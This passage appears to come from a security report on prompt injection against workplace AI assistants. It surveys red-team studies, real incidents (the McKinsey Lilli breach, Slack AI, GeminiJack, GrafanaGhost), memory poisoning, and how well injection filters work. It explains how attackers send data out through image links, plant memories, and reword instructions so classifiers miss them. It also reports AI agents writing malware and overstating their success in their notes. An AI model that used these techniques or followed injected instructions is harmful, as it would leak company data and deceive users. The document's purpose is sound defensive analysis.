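Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison in November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which an assistant has tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user asks the assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attacker controls some text in the last tool result, the booking confirmation. An attempt succeeds only if the assistant's next step is to call the tool the attacker chose, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

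The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even though it would have followed the same injection towards an innocent-looking goal. Harmless goals test whether the model ignores instructions in data, separately from whether it knows that certain actions are dangerous. The researchers add that an attacker might build a harmful sequence out of steps that each look innocent. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administration, but together they amount to ransomware.

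The attack used eight teams of two AI agents. Each agent could test up to 20 candidate texts, so each scenario faced at most 320 queries. The agents could see the highest-scoring texts so far, post notes on their team's whiteboard and read summaries of the other teams' notes. Each team began with a strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model.

The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model in the study. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each defending model resisted every attempt by Argon's agents.

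| Defending model | Resisted the first 150 queries | Resisted the full budget of up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

Argon did far better than the other models, but the attack still succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Thirteen of those successes came in the first 150 queries and 21 in the rest of the budget, so the attack showed no sign of running out of new successes when the query budget ran out, and a real attacker can keep going. By comparison, attacks reused from a public competition among human testers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, and a buyer who saw only that figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

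Weaker attackers rarely beat Argon. In the main comparison, three smaller Gemini models failed to beat it in any scenario within 150 queries, though another set of results in the study puts its resistance to Gemini 3.8 Flash at 99.1% rather than 100%. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 beat it in about 3% of scenarios. That share is small, but anyone can download those two models, and no provider can cut off a criminal who runs one privately.

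Argon was a better attacker partly because its agents checked the leaderboard more often and gathered sooner around approaches that were working. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look like something the user's task required, much as the texts that had worked on GPT-5 did, and at rewording requests so that the defending model did not become suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models skilled at prompt injection are also skilled at other kinds of hacking, since Argon scored far higher than the other attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws. With only five attacker models to compare, this is only a reasonable guess.

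Attackers can also use what they learn from one victim against the next. In another experiment, Argon's agents attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, and the model resisted 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the agents could add each successful approach to a shared collection and use it in later scenarios, that share fell to 5%. A criminal group attacking many companies that use the same assistant would have the same advantage.

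The defending model's private reasoning can also help an attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% if Gemini could read Argon's reasoning. A company that shows its assistant's full reasoning to users, or records it where outsiders can read it, gives attackers useful feedback.

These results measure what a model can do without surrounding safeguards, and a company's assistant should have more protection. The researchers switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, along with safety classifiers that might have stopped Argon from helping with an attack. The agents also saw detailed scores, which an outsider attacking a live product would have to infer from its responses. Because the goals were harmless, the study cannot show how often Argon would have sent a confidential file instead of recording a heart rate.

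In a separate test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with its usual defences on. Their agents succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with 2 of 80 for an attack from Prompt Siren, an open-source toolkit. In the main experiment, attacks on the same model succeeded in 99 scenarios out of 100. The defences probably account for some of the difference, but this test cannot show how much, because the attacker here was GLM-5.3, it had 25 queries instead of 320, and the cases were different. The researchers did not test Argon at full budget against a model with all its defences on, which is the result a company would most like to have.

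### An AI agent gets into McKinsey's assistant

The same cycle of trying something, reading the response and trying again also finds flaws in ordinary software. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent built by CodeWall used this cycle to get into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. Lilli lets more than 43,000 employees chat with a model and search decades of the firm's research. According to CodeWall, the agent started with only a domain name and within two hours could read and change the whole production database.

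The agent first found documentation that McKinsey had left open to the internet. It described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which programs send requests to Lilli, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of these endpoints wrote users' search queries to the database. Each request contained field names and their values. McKinsey's programmers had used parameterised queries to protect the values against SQL injection, but they put the field names directly into the SQL command. Few programmers would expect an attack there, because users normally type the values and the software supplies the names.

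The database's error messages repeated, word for word, the field names the agent sent. Over fifteen attempts, the agent used those messages to work out how the command was built, until the database began returning live data. CodeWall says that a widely used scanning tool had missed the flaw and that McKinsey's own scanners had found no problems in over two years of operation. The agent could follow up an odd error message, whereas a scanner mostly runs known tests.

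By CodeWall's count, the database held 46.5 million chat messages in readable form, records of 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also held Lilli's system prompts. The agent could write to the database, so CodeWall says an attacker with the same access could have rewritten those prompts with a single command. CodeWall says it limited its own testing to verification.

An attacker who can rewrite the system prompt does not need prompt injection. In every conversation, the model would treat the attacker's words as the operator's instructions, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would obey them. An attacker could have instructed Lilli to slip errors into financial advice or to stop refusing certain requests, and consultants would have had little reason to doubt an internal tool. CodeWall adds that companies rarely keep version histories of their prompts or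 check them for unauthorised changes.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because CodeWall mostly counts what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what someone actually took. However, McKinsey's statement covers only client information and does not mention employees' data or the system prompts. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the blog post before publication, so McKinsey at least had a chance to object to its figures.

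Claims about the agent's independence need more care, partly because CodeWall sells automated security testing and benefits from an impressive story. DHInsights reports that the agent chose McKinsey as a target on its own, but CodeWall wrote only that the agent suggested McKinsey and that "we decided to point" it there. CodeWall also says that no human took part in the attack itself, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

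The security consultancy SRLabs was not much impressed by the role of AI in the McKinsey case. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how the news prompted them to look at the public assistant of another large, unnamed organisation. They found the address of its server in the code that the web page sends to every visitor. A malformed request to that server returned a developer error page containing the administrator's username and password. With those they could read every conversation, change how the assistant behaved and collect working login tokens for the organisation's Microsoft accounts. One token gave access to the profiles of millions of current and former employees.

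No step in that attack required an AI agent, or much skill. Rehme and colleagues blame the pressure to launch assistants quickly, which keeps attention on the model and away from the server it runs on. They add that assistants routinely collect powerful credentials to reach documents and calendars, so an ordinary mistake exposes more than it would on an ordinary website. DHInsights reports that the AI testing company Promptfoo reached a similar conclusion about Lilli, calling it a conventional failure that went further than usual because the prompts, documents, settings and chat histories were all in the same system.

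This is a fair correction to the headlines, but AI still matters. Anyone who looked could have broken into the server that SRLabs examined, but Lilli's flaw was in an unusual place, and scans had missed it for two years. An agent that can follow up odd error messages can search for such flaws at many companies at once with little effort. The flaws that went unnoticed because nobody had time to find them are now the most exposed.

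### What criminals are known to be doing

Everything so far in this section comes from researchers. Criminals have taken an interest in prompt injection, but most of the attacks caught in use are crude.

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections on the public web, using several monthly snapshots from the Common Crawl archive, each covering 2 to 3 billion pages. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and many of these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many pages that involved, so the increase could reflect a fairly small number of sites.

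Google's method also limits what the scan could find. Google first searched for well-known phrases from earlier injections, then had a model and human reviewers examine only the matches. An injection that a search loop had refined to look like a normal bill would contain none of those phrases. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it cannot include anyone's email, where an attack on an enterprise assistant is more likely to arrive. The finding that web injections are unsophisticated therefore partly reflects the scan's bias toward injections that are easy to spot.

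The security company Forcepoint also studied web injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

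The phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October is closer to the threat a company faces. According to Mascellino, the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that spam filters trusted. It contained a password-protected attachment, which many security tools cannot open to inspect, and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the message as genuine or urgent. The attack needed the assistant only to persuade the employee to open the email, not to steal anything. Barracuda did not say how many people received the email or whether any assistant followed the hidden instructions.

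Criminals can also buy tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes products on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden injections. Prices start at about $150 a month. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates these findings to July 2026. The calendar invitations are the cleverest, because some calendars add them automatically, so the assistant may summarise one before the employee has accepted or even seen it. Other samples were clumsy, such as a PDF with its instruction in a part of the file that an assistant might never read.

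Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers, not from real attacks. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to prompt injection because tricking people still works well. This is speculative, but it fits the Barracuda email, which used the assistant to help trick a person. If the explanation is correct, the lull depends on criminals' incentives, which could change quickly as assistants gain access to more data and can take more actions.

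Attacks on the software around AI systems are better documented. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used the Drift chatbot's access tokens to get into companies' Salesforce systems. It also reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a program companies use to connect their software to language models, within 36 hours, and targeted databases that held the companies' keys to AI services. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool, sold in criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys so that someone else pays for the AI.

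Investigators can seldom show that an attacker used AI, because the victim sees an email or a series of requests to a server, and these look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. One exception is an AI agent that hijacks models left exposed online and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Markovic (2026) reported this in October in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

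Sophos found another case in May 2026, when an attacker left a whole development system on a device inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents on the system were writing malware and testing it against commercial security products, using each result to guide the next attempt. They produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection in days, where a human developer would have needed weeks. The agents recorded success almost everywhere in their notes. The evidence did not fully support those claims, but the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

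That attacker was running a search loop, but testing malware against security products instead of injected text against an assistant. Sophos found no AI inside the finished malware, so a victim with only the malware would not have known how the attacker made it. Sophos therefore believes that AI plays a part in more attacks than any security company can prove, although it also says that nobody has confirmed fully autonomous intrusions on a large scale. Proof would be even harder to find for prompt injection. If a model revised an email three hundred times against a practice copy of Copilot, the victim would receive one ordinary message, and the failed versions would exist only on the attacker's machines.

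## Listing what the assistant reads, reaches and can send

A company can find out what text its assistant reads, what data and tools the assistant can reach, and how data could get out, even though the company cannot watch an attacker practise. The defender lists these first because later decisions depend on them. For example, nobody can judge how useful a filter is without knowing which text passes through it.

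Suppose a manufacturer has an assistant for its purchasing department. Current and prospective suppliers write to a shared mailbox that receives 10,000 emails a day from outside the company. The assistant reads each email as it arrives, searches the company's contracts for the relevant terms, and answers routine questions by email. Buyers such as Priya can also ask it questions in a chat window. The purchasing manager built the assistant in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming.

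Whose account the assistant uses, what it remembers and how data could leave other than by email all matter to an attacker. Most people in the department would leave these out and say that the assistant reads supplier email, looks things up in the contracts and writes back.

### Who can write what the assistant reads

Companies often know roughly who can read a folder or chat channel, but for prompt injection it matters more who can write in it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* shows this with an August 2024 test of Slack AI, which uses a company's Slack messages to answer questions. A user had saved an API key, a kind of password for programs, in a private channel. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel, so they created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there.

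When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction. It answered with a fake error message and a link to log in again. The link's URL contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the user's private channel as its source, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and said that all members can search public channels by design. That is true, but it only explains who can read the channels. Slack patched the flaw on 20 August, the day the researchers published. Slack (2024) says the attack worked only in very limited circumstances, for someone who already had an account in the workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The need for an account is a real obstacle, but a criminal with one employee's stolen password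 would get past it.

The obstacle may also have disappeared before the patch. On 14 August, Slack AI began drawing on uploaded files and Google Drive documents as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that an outsider could now get instructions to Slack AI through a PDF that an employee downloaded and uploaded to Slack. A list of sources made on 13 August would have been out of date a day later, so someone has to recheck the list whenever the vendor adds a feature.

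Outsiders could write directly to the sources that Google's Gemini Enterprise searched. The security company Noma found a flaw in the assistant and named it GeminiJack; Paganini (2025) quotes Noma's report in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The attacker hid instructions in a document shared with an employee, or in an email or calendar invitation. When the employee later searched for something routine, such as budget plans, Gemini retrieved the attacker's text and searched the company's mail, calendars and documents for whatever the attacker had specified. It sent the results out in an image address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

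Noma's researchers explain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that Gemini could search so widely because an administrator chooses its data sources in advance and every later query can use all of them. The risk of a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is easier to see when it is listed with everything else the same query can reach. Paganini writes that one injection could have taken years of email, but this probably describes what Gemini could search rather than what one injection could send out, since a web address holds only a limited amount of text.

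Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, and Google had resolved it by November. Google also separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. But Noma's research lead says in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google has not disclosed how the fix works. Customers therefore can't judge how well it would work against a different invitation, and should keep calendars on the list of sources that strangers can write to.

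Some sources don't look like messages, such as the payment description in the bunq test. Logs, the records software keeps of requests and errors, are another example, because they can contain text from a stranger's request. Grafana, a program companies use to monitor servers and business figures, has an AI assistant that reads logs. In April 2026 Noma announced GrafanaGhost, an attack that used a crafted web address to get instructions to this assistant. The attack again sent company data out in the address of an image. Grafana blocked images from outside sites, but Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* explains that an old way of writing web addresses made an outside server look like an internal path.

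Noma said the attack needed no action from the user. Grafana's security chief, Joe McManus, disputes this in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*. He says the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it had pointed out that they were malicious. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed the user no warning, according to a summary on daily.dev.

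The two companies can't both be right about the warning, and both have a reputation at stake. A defender making a list doesn't need to settle the argument, because McManus's own account describes the assistant reading malicious text in logs, and Grafana patched the fault in its image check. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, says the danger depends on whether a company has the AI features switched on, how outside data gets in, and what limits it puts on outgoing traffic. A company that has already listed these things can work out its own exposure.

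Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, one through logs and another through the feature that personalises search. Google has since fixed both flaws.

To check each source on the list, a defender can use the least trusted account that can write there to add a harmless sentence containing a made-up word, then ask the assistant about that word. If the answer includes the sentence, people with that level of access can put text in front of the model. If it doesn't, they may still be able to, because the assistant may retrieve the same sentence for a different question.

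### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants save facts and preferences between conversations. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that an ordinary injection usually stops having an effect when the conversation ends, but the assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

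The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons were trying to do this, and Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts meant to plant a favourable memory. All came from legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

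Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't measure how many assistants now hold a planted memory. Microsoft says the success of these attempts varies between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in Copilot no longer occurs.

A purchasing assistant is an obvious target. A supplier could win orders by getting the assistant to remember it as the most reliable source of steel. No data leaves, so a defender who looks only for data theft would miss the attack. The inventory should therefore record what the assistant can save, which text can cause it to save something, and who can inspect and delete what it saves. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot can inspect and delete saved memories in its settings, or turn memory off.

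Microsoft also suggests searching email and Teams messages for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should find links from careless marketers, but an attacker can avoid detection by choosing other words.

### Every way out

Most people would list email as a way for data to leave, but may not notice how much freedom the assistant has in using it. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common mistakes in company-built agents. One is letting the model choose an email's recipient while it runs, because a successful injection can then supply the attacker's address.

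A broad definition of how data can leave makes the less obvious routes easier to find. Data can leave through anything the assistant writes that an outsider can read, and through any request it triggers that an outsider can observe. This definition covers the images in GeminiJack and GrafanaGhost and the login link in Slack AI.

Link previews can also send data out. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that programs such as Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show its title and a picture. If a hijacked chatbot posts an address with private data in it, the preview sends the data to the attacker's server before anyone clicks. Software that posts to Slack can turn previews off for its own messages.

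Data can reach an attacker without leaving the company's services. Dataconomy (2026) reports that researchers at Miggo Security sent a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, it copied private calendar data into the description of an event that the attacker could read. A defender watching for connections to unfamiliar servers would have seen nothing unusual. Shared calendars, documents and chat channels therefore belong on the list if outsiders can open them.

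A list of approved addresses can also let data out, as it did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in the kind of request a browser makes for an image. Willison describes an email whose injected instructions used this to send the contents of dozens of messages, some financial or medical, to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Defenders reviewing approved addresses should therefore look for services that store the data in a request, as well as services that pass it on.

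### The purchasing assistant's inventory

The table gives a first inventory for the purchasing assistant. The last column marks Willison's three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

| What to list | In the purchasing assistant | Who controls it | Willison's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | 10,000 outside emails a day, with attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Untrusted content |
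| Stored documents | Contracts, with prices and terms | Staff file them, but suppliers wrote much of the text | Private data, untrusted content |
| Account | The purchasing manager's | The manager, and whoever grants the manager access | Sets how much private data is in reach |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers and on buyers' preferences | Any text that can get the assistant to save a note | Keeps untrusted content for later |
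| Tools | Contract search; email to any address | The model picks the search terms and the recipient | Private data, outside communication |
| Other ways out | Images and links in chat answers | The model writes the address and the browser requests it | Outside communication |
| Task: replying to a supplier | Reads an email, searches the contracts, sends an answer | A stranger can start it | All three meet |
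| Task: answering a buyer in chat | Retrieves emails and contracts, displays an answer | A buyer starts it, but may get a stranger's email in the results | All three meet if images load automatically or the buyer clicks a link |

Everything else is listed because of the two tasks at the bottom. The company bought the assistant to reply to suppliers, and that task brings the three conditions together thousands of times a day with no employee present. The chat window is easier to overlook, but even if the company removed the email tool, an injected email could still leak contract prices through an image in an answer to Priya.

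Contracts have two entries in the last column because a document can be confidential and still contain an outsider's words. A supplier who drafts a contract can hide an instruction in an appendix, and once someone files the contract, the assistant will find that instruction in a trusted store.

### Old permissions and borrowed accounts

The table shows that the assistant can search contracts, but the files it can open depend on its account, and most accounts have access that people have forgotten about. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* gives the example of an employee who changes department and keeps access to the old department's files, which Copilot can then use in its answers. If the purchasing manager used to work in human resources and can still open salary files, a search tool that signs in as the manager may be able to open them too.

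These permissions existed before AI, but they did less harm when a person had to know where to look, whereas an assistant searches everything at once. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the governance company Syskit of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools. In 41% of organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff without restriction, and in 35% current users could still open former employees' files.

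In Syskit's survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Syskit sells tools for this problem and benefits from alarming numbers, though this gap is hard to dismiss. Being slow to produce a report doesn't prove that respondents lack the knowledge, but a defender still needs the report.

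Old permissions become riskier when an assistant uses someone else's account. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent, called the maker, can connect a tool with their own login. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the agent then uses the maker's access whoever is talking to it, so a user may retrieve things that only the maker should see. The rule that retrieval covers only what the employee may open doesn't prevent this, because the tool signs in as the maker. The purchasing assistant receives 10,000 outside emails, so the people sending it messages include strangers.

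Sources disagree about whose login tools use by default. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* says it is the maker's. Microsoft's February 2026 post on common mistakes says it is the end user's, but also that certain tools default to the maker's. The documentation says only that makers can choose either unless an administrator prevents it. The safe course is therefore to check the setting on every tool.

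Administrators can now block makers' logins. A Microsoft notice on the itelio website gave 25 August 2026 as the date of general release, with the block off by default. When the block is on, each tool needs a signed-in user, so agents that work in the background stop working. The purchasing assistant, which answers suppliers at night, would therefore need another arrangement, such as its own account with access only to the contracts.

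### Tools and software nobody listed

Staff other than the purchasing manager may also have connected tools to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI agents to data and other programs. The programs that provide these links are called MCP servers. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on 500 public MCP servers that the AI security vendor Reco examined. Half could run commands on the computer they were installed on, more than 80% could read or write its files, and about three-quarters could contact outside servers. Reco also reports that 62% of agents combine these three abilities in a single package.

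Anyone can find these 500 servers, and they may differ from the ones companies install. Reco's figures are still a reason to record what each tool can do as well as why someone installed it. A buyer might add a currency converter that can also read every file on the machine, and an injection could use that access.

Companies can also lose track of their agents. Microsoft warns that people can still call a published agent that nobody has used for weeks, and that agents may keep running after their owner has left the company. Microsoft's inventory for administrators lists each Copilot Studio agent with its owner and recent use. This is a good starting point, but defenders have to look elsewhere for agents that staff have built with other companies' products.

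Finally, the list has to include the ordinary software around the model, because CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's Lilli through such software. GitGuardian's *Security Research* page describes a path traversal flaw at Smithery.ai, a company that hosts MCP servers for others. In a path traversal, a request for one file can reach files outside the permitted folder. The flaw compromised more than 3,000 servers and exposed thousands of API keys. A customer could have lost its keys even if it had configured its own assistant perfectly.

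Running the model in-house doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on a company's own machines. GCVE's *Recent comments* summarizes research by the security company Cyera on a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read its memory without logging in. The memory contained users' messages, system prompts and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Cyera estimated that the flaw might affect 300,000 servers.

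For the purchasing assistant, this means adding the server it runs on, the database that holds its past conversations, any outside company that hosts its tools, and every place where someone has stored a password or key. Microsoft found that people building agents had pasted keys into the agents' instructions during testing and left them there, where anyone who can view an agent's settings may be able to copy them.

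## Deciding what a filter is worth

Strangers wrote much of the text on the purchasing assistant's inventory, and the obvious response is to screen it before the model reads it. A point filter checks a single input or output and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Security companies sell these filters, and some assistants have one built in, such as the Copilot classifier that EchoLeak got past. A filter can still be worth having, but its advertised score is a poor predictor of how much it will help.

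### What each kind of filter checks

The simplest filter is a list of words and phrases. Shire and Kim (2026) wrote one as a baseline for comparing filters in *PIDS-Bench*. It looked for attempts to override the model's instructions, requests for its system prompt, requests to play a role, and signs of encoded text. On their main test set, the list raised almost no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of attacks. Because a word list can't distinguish a discussion of an attack from the attack itself, it also flagged 22.9% of a collection of harmless texts about security, such as explanations of how prompt injection works.

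A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from thousands of attacks and harmless texts. It scores how likely each new text is to be an attack, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. This catches wording that isn't on any list of known attacks, provided it resembles the attacks in the training data. Shire and Kim's best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test set. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the classifier also flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections.

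Moving the threshold didn't solve this, because the classifier often gave harmless text high scores. In one training run, it scored 32% of the harmless security texts at 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three classifiers, and no threshold on any of them kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of the public prompts. They chose difficult text on purpose, so ordinary office traffic shouldn't be expected to produce the same rates. But text on other subjects can be difficult too. In another test, a simpler classifier, which counts words and word pairs, flagged none of the medical passages but 25% of the legal ones, which matters for the purchasing assistant because it reads contracts all day.

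Another option is to have a second language model judge whether an email contains an attack. A judge can follow the meaning of a paragraph, but its verdict depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four wordings on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that detected 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Larger models may judge better, but any judge has to read the attacker's text, and the attacker can write that text to mislead the judge.

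Some companies mark outside text instead of blocking it. A technique called Spotlighting transforms or labels the text to indicate its source to the model, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the text. Neither technique blocks genuine emails, but both depend on the model following the company's instructions over the attacker's.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a defense should check whether the assistant's next action follows from the user's request, whereas all these methods check whether a text resembles an injection. A filter that reads only the email cannot distinguish a supplier's routine change of address from an attack. He, Wang and colleagues got instructions past a classifier by rewriting them as statements with no commands, which kept the attack's goal but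 removed the features the classifier had learned to detect.

### What 95% detection means for 10,000 emails

Suppose the purchasing assistant receives 10,000 emails a day, 10 of which carry injections, and a vendor offers a filter that detects 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day, the filter catches 9.5 of the 10 attacks and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails. The company therefore gets about 109 alerts a day, and fewer than one in eleven is a real attack. An attack still reaches the assistant every two days on average.

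If someone in purchasing spends two minutes on each flagged email, the checking takes more than three and a half hours a day. If the software deletes flagged mail instead, the company loses about 100 genuine supplier messages a day. The vendor could truthfully say that the filter is 99% accurate, but a filter that let everything through would be 99.9% accurate because attacks are so rare.

Real filters have done worse than this imaginary one. Fomin tested several filters, without retraining them, on a mixture of public collections. The table applies the rates he measured to the same mailbox.

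| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged | Attacks missed per day, out of 10 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imaginary vendor's filter | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 100 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 40 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 8% | 4.2% | 9.2 | 420 |
| Deepset's classifier | 99.8% | 82.4% | 0.02 | 8,232 |
| AI judge, least suspicious question | 11% | 1.4% | 8.9 | 140 |
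| AI judge, most suspicious question | 93% | 18.9% | 0.7 | 1,888 |

PromptGuard 2 would raise a tolerable number of false alarms but miss most of the attacks. Deepset's classifier would catch nearly all of the attacks but also flag most of the suppliers' legitimate mail.

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and his paper favours a rival method that reads a model's internal activations, so he had some reason to make the other filters look bad. But his own detector also had trouble with email. Trained only on other collections, it flagged about 17% of old messages from the energy company Enron. It flagged 0.4% of a collection of general questions and requests. A purchasing mailbox looks more like Enron's email than like general questions, so a false-alarm rate that a vendor measured on chat may be far too low.

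Published scores can also be too high because of how researchers build the tests. Many test sets combine several collections, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text. A classifier can then score well by learning which collection a text came from. Fomin checked for this by leaving a whole collection out of the training data. On one collection, accuracy was 94.5% when the detector had trained on other texts from that source and 69.1% when it had trained on none. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a similar flaw in an early version of its test set. The typical attack was about 20 words long and the typical harmless document about 120, so a classifier could get nearly everything right from length alone. The researchers fixed this by placing the attacks inside full-length documents.

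### When the attacker is trying to beat the filter

Unlike most of these tests, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) aimed its attacks at particular defences. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used human testers as well as automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods, choosing the automated method that seemed most promising for each defence. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

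Four of the twelve defenses were filters, and two were the marking techniques. The table gives the results for an assistant running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive rate is the share of 80 scenarios in which the search found a working injection within 800 tries.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
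| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best and stopped every static one, but with it switched on, the assistant completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Some of that resistance probably came from blocking a lot of content, whether or not it was malicious. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this much resistance if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

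The attacks got through because they looked like routine office work, much like those Hofer and colleagues later found against GPT-5. Many presented the harmful action as company procedure, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block real procedures.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the filter. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the static attack never worked, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. PromptGuard left that figure at 75%, PIGuard reduced it to 49% and Spotlighting to 47%, although the researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate against this model too. A vendor demonstrating a filter with GPT-5 Mini could have truthfully reported that no static attack succeeded, but this would not have shown that the filter helped, because the static attack also failed without one.

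A cleverer check called MELON did little better. It runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to the outside text rather than the user. On one open-weight model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how it worked. The figure rose to 95% when the attacker did, because the search found injections that didn't trigger the malicious tool call during the summary run.

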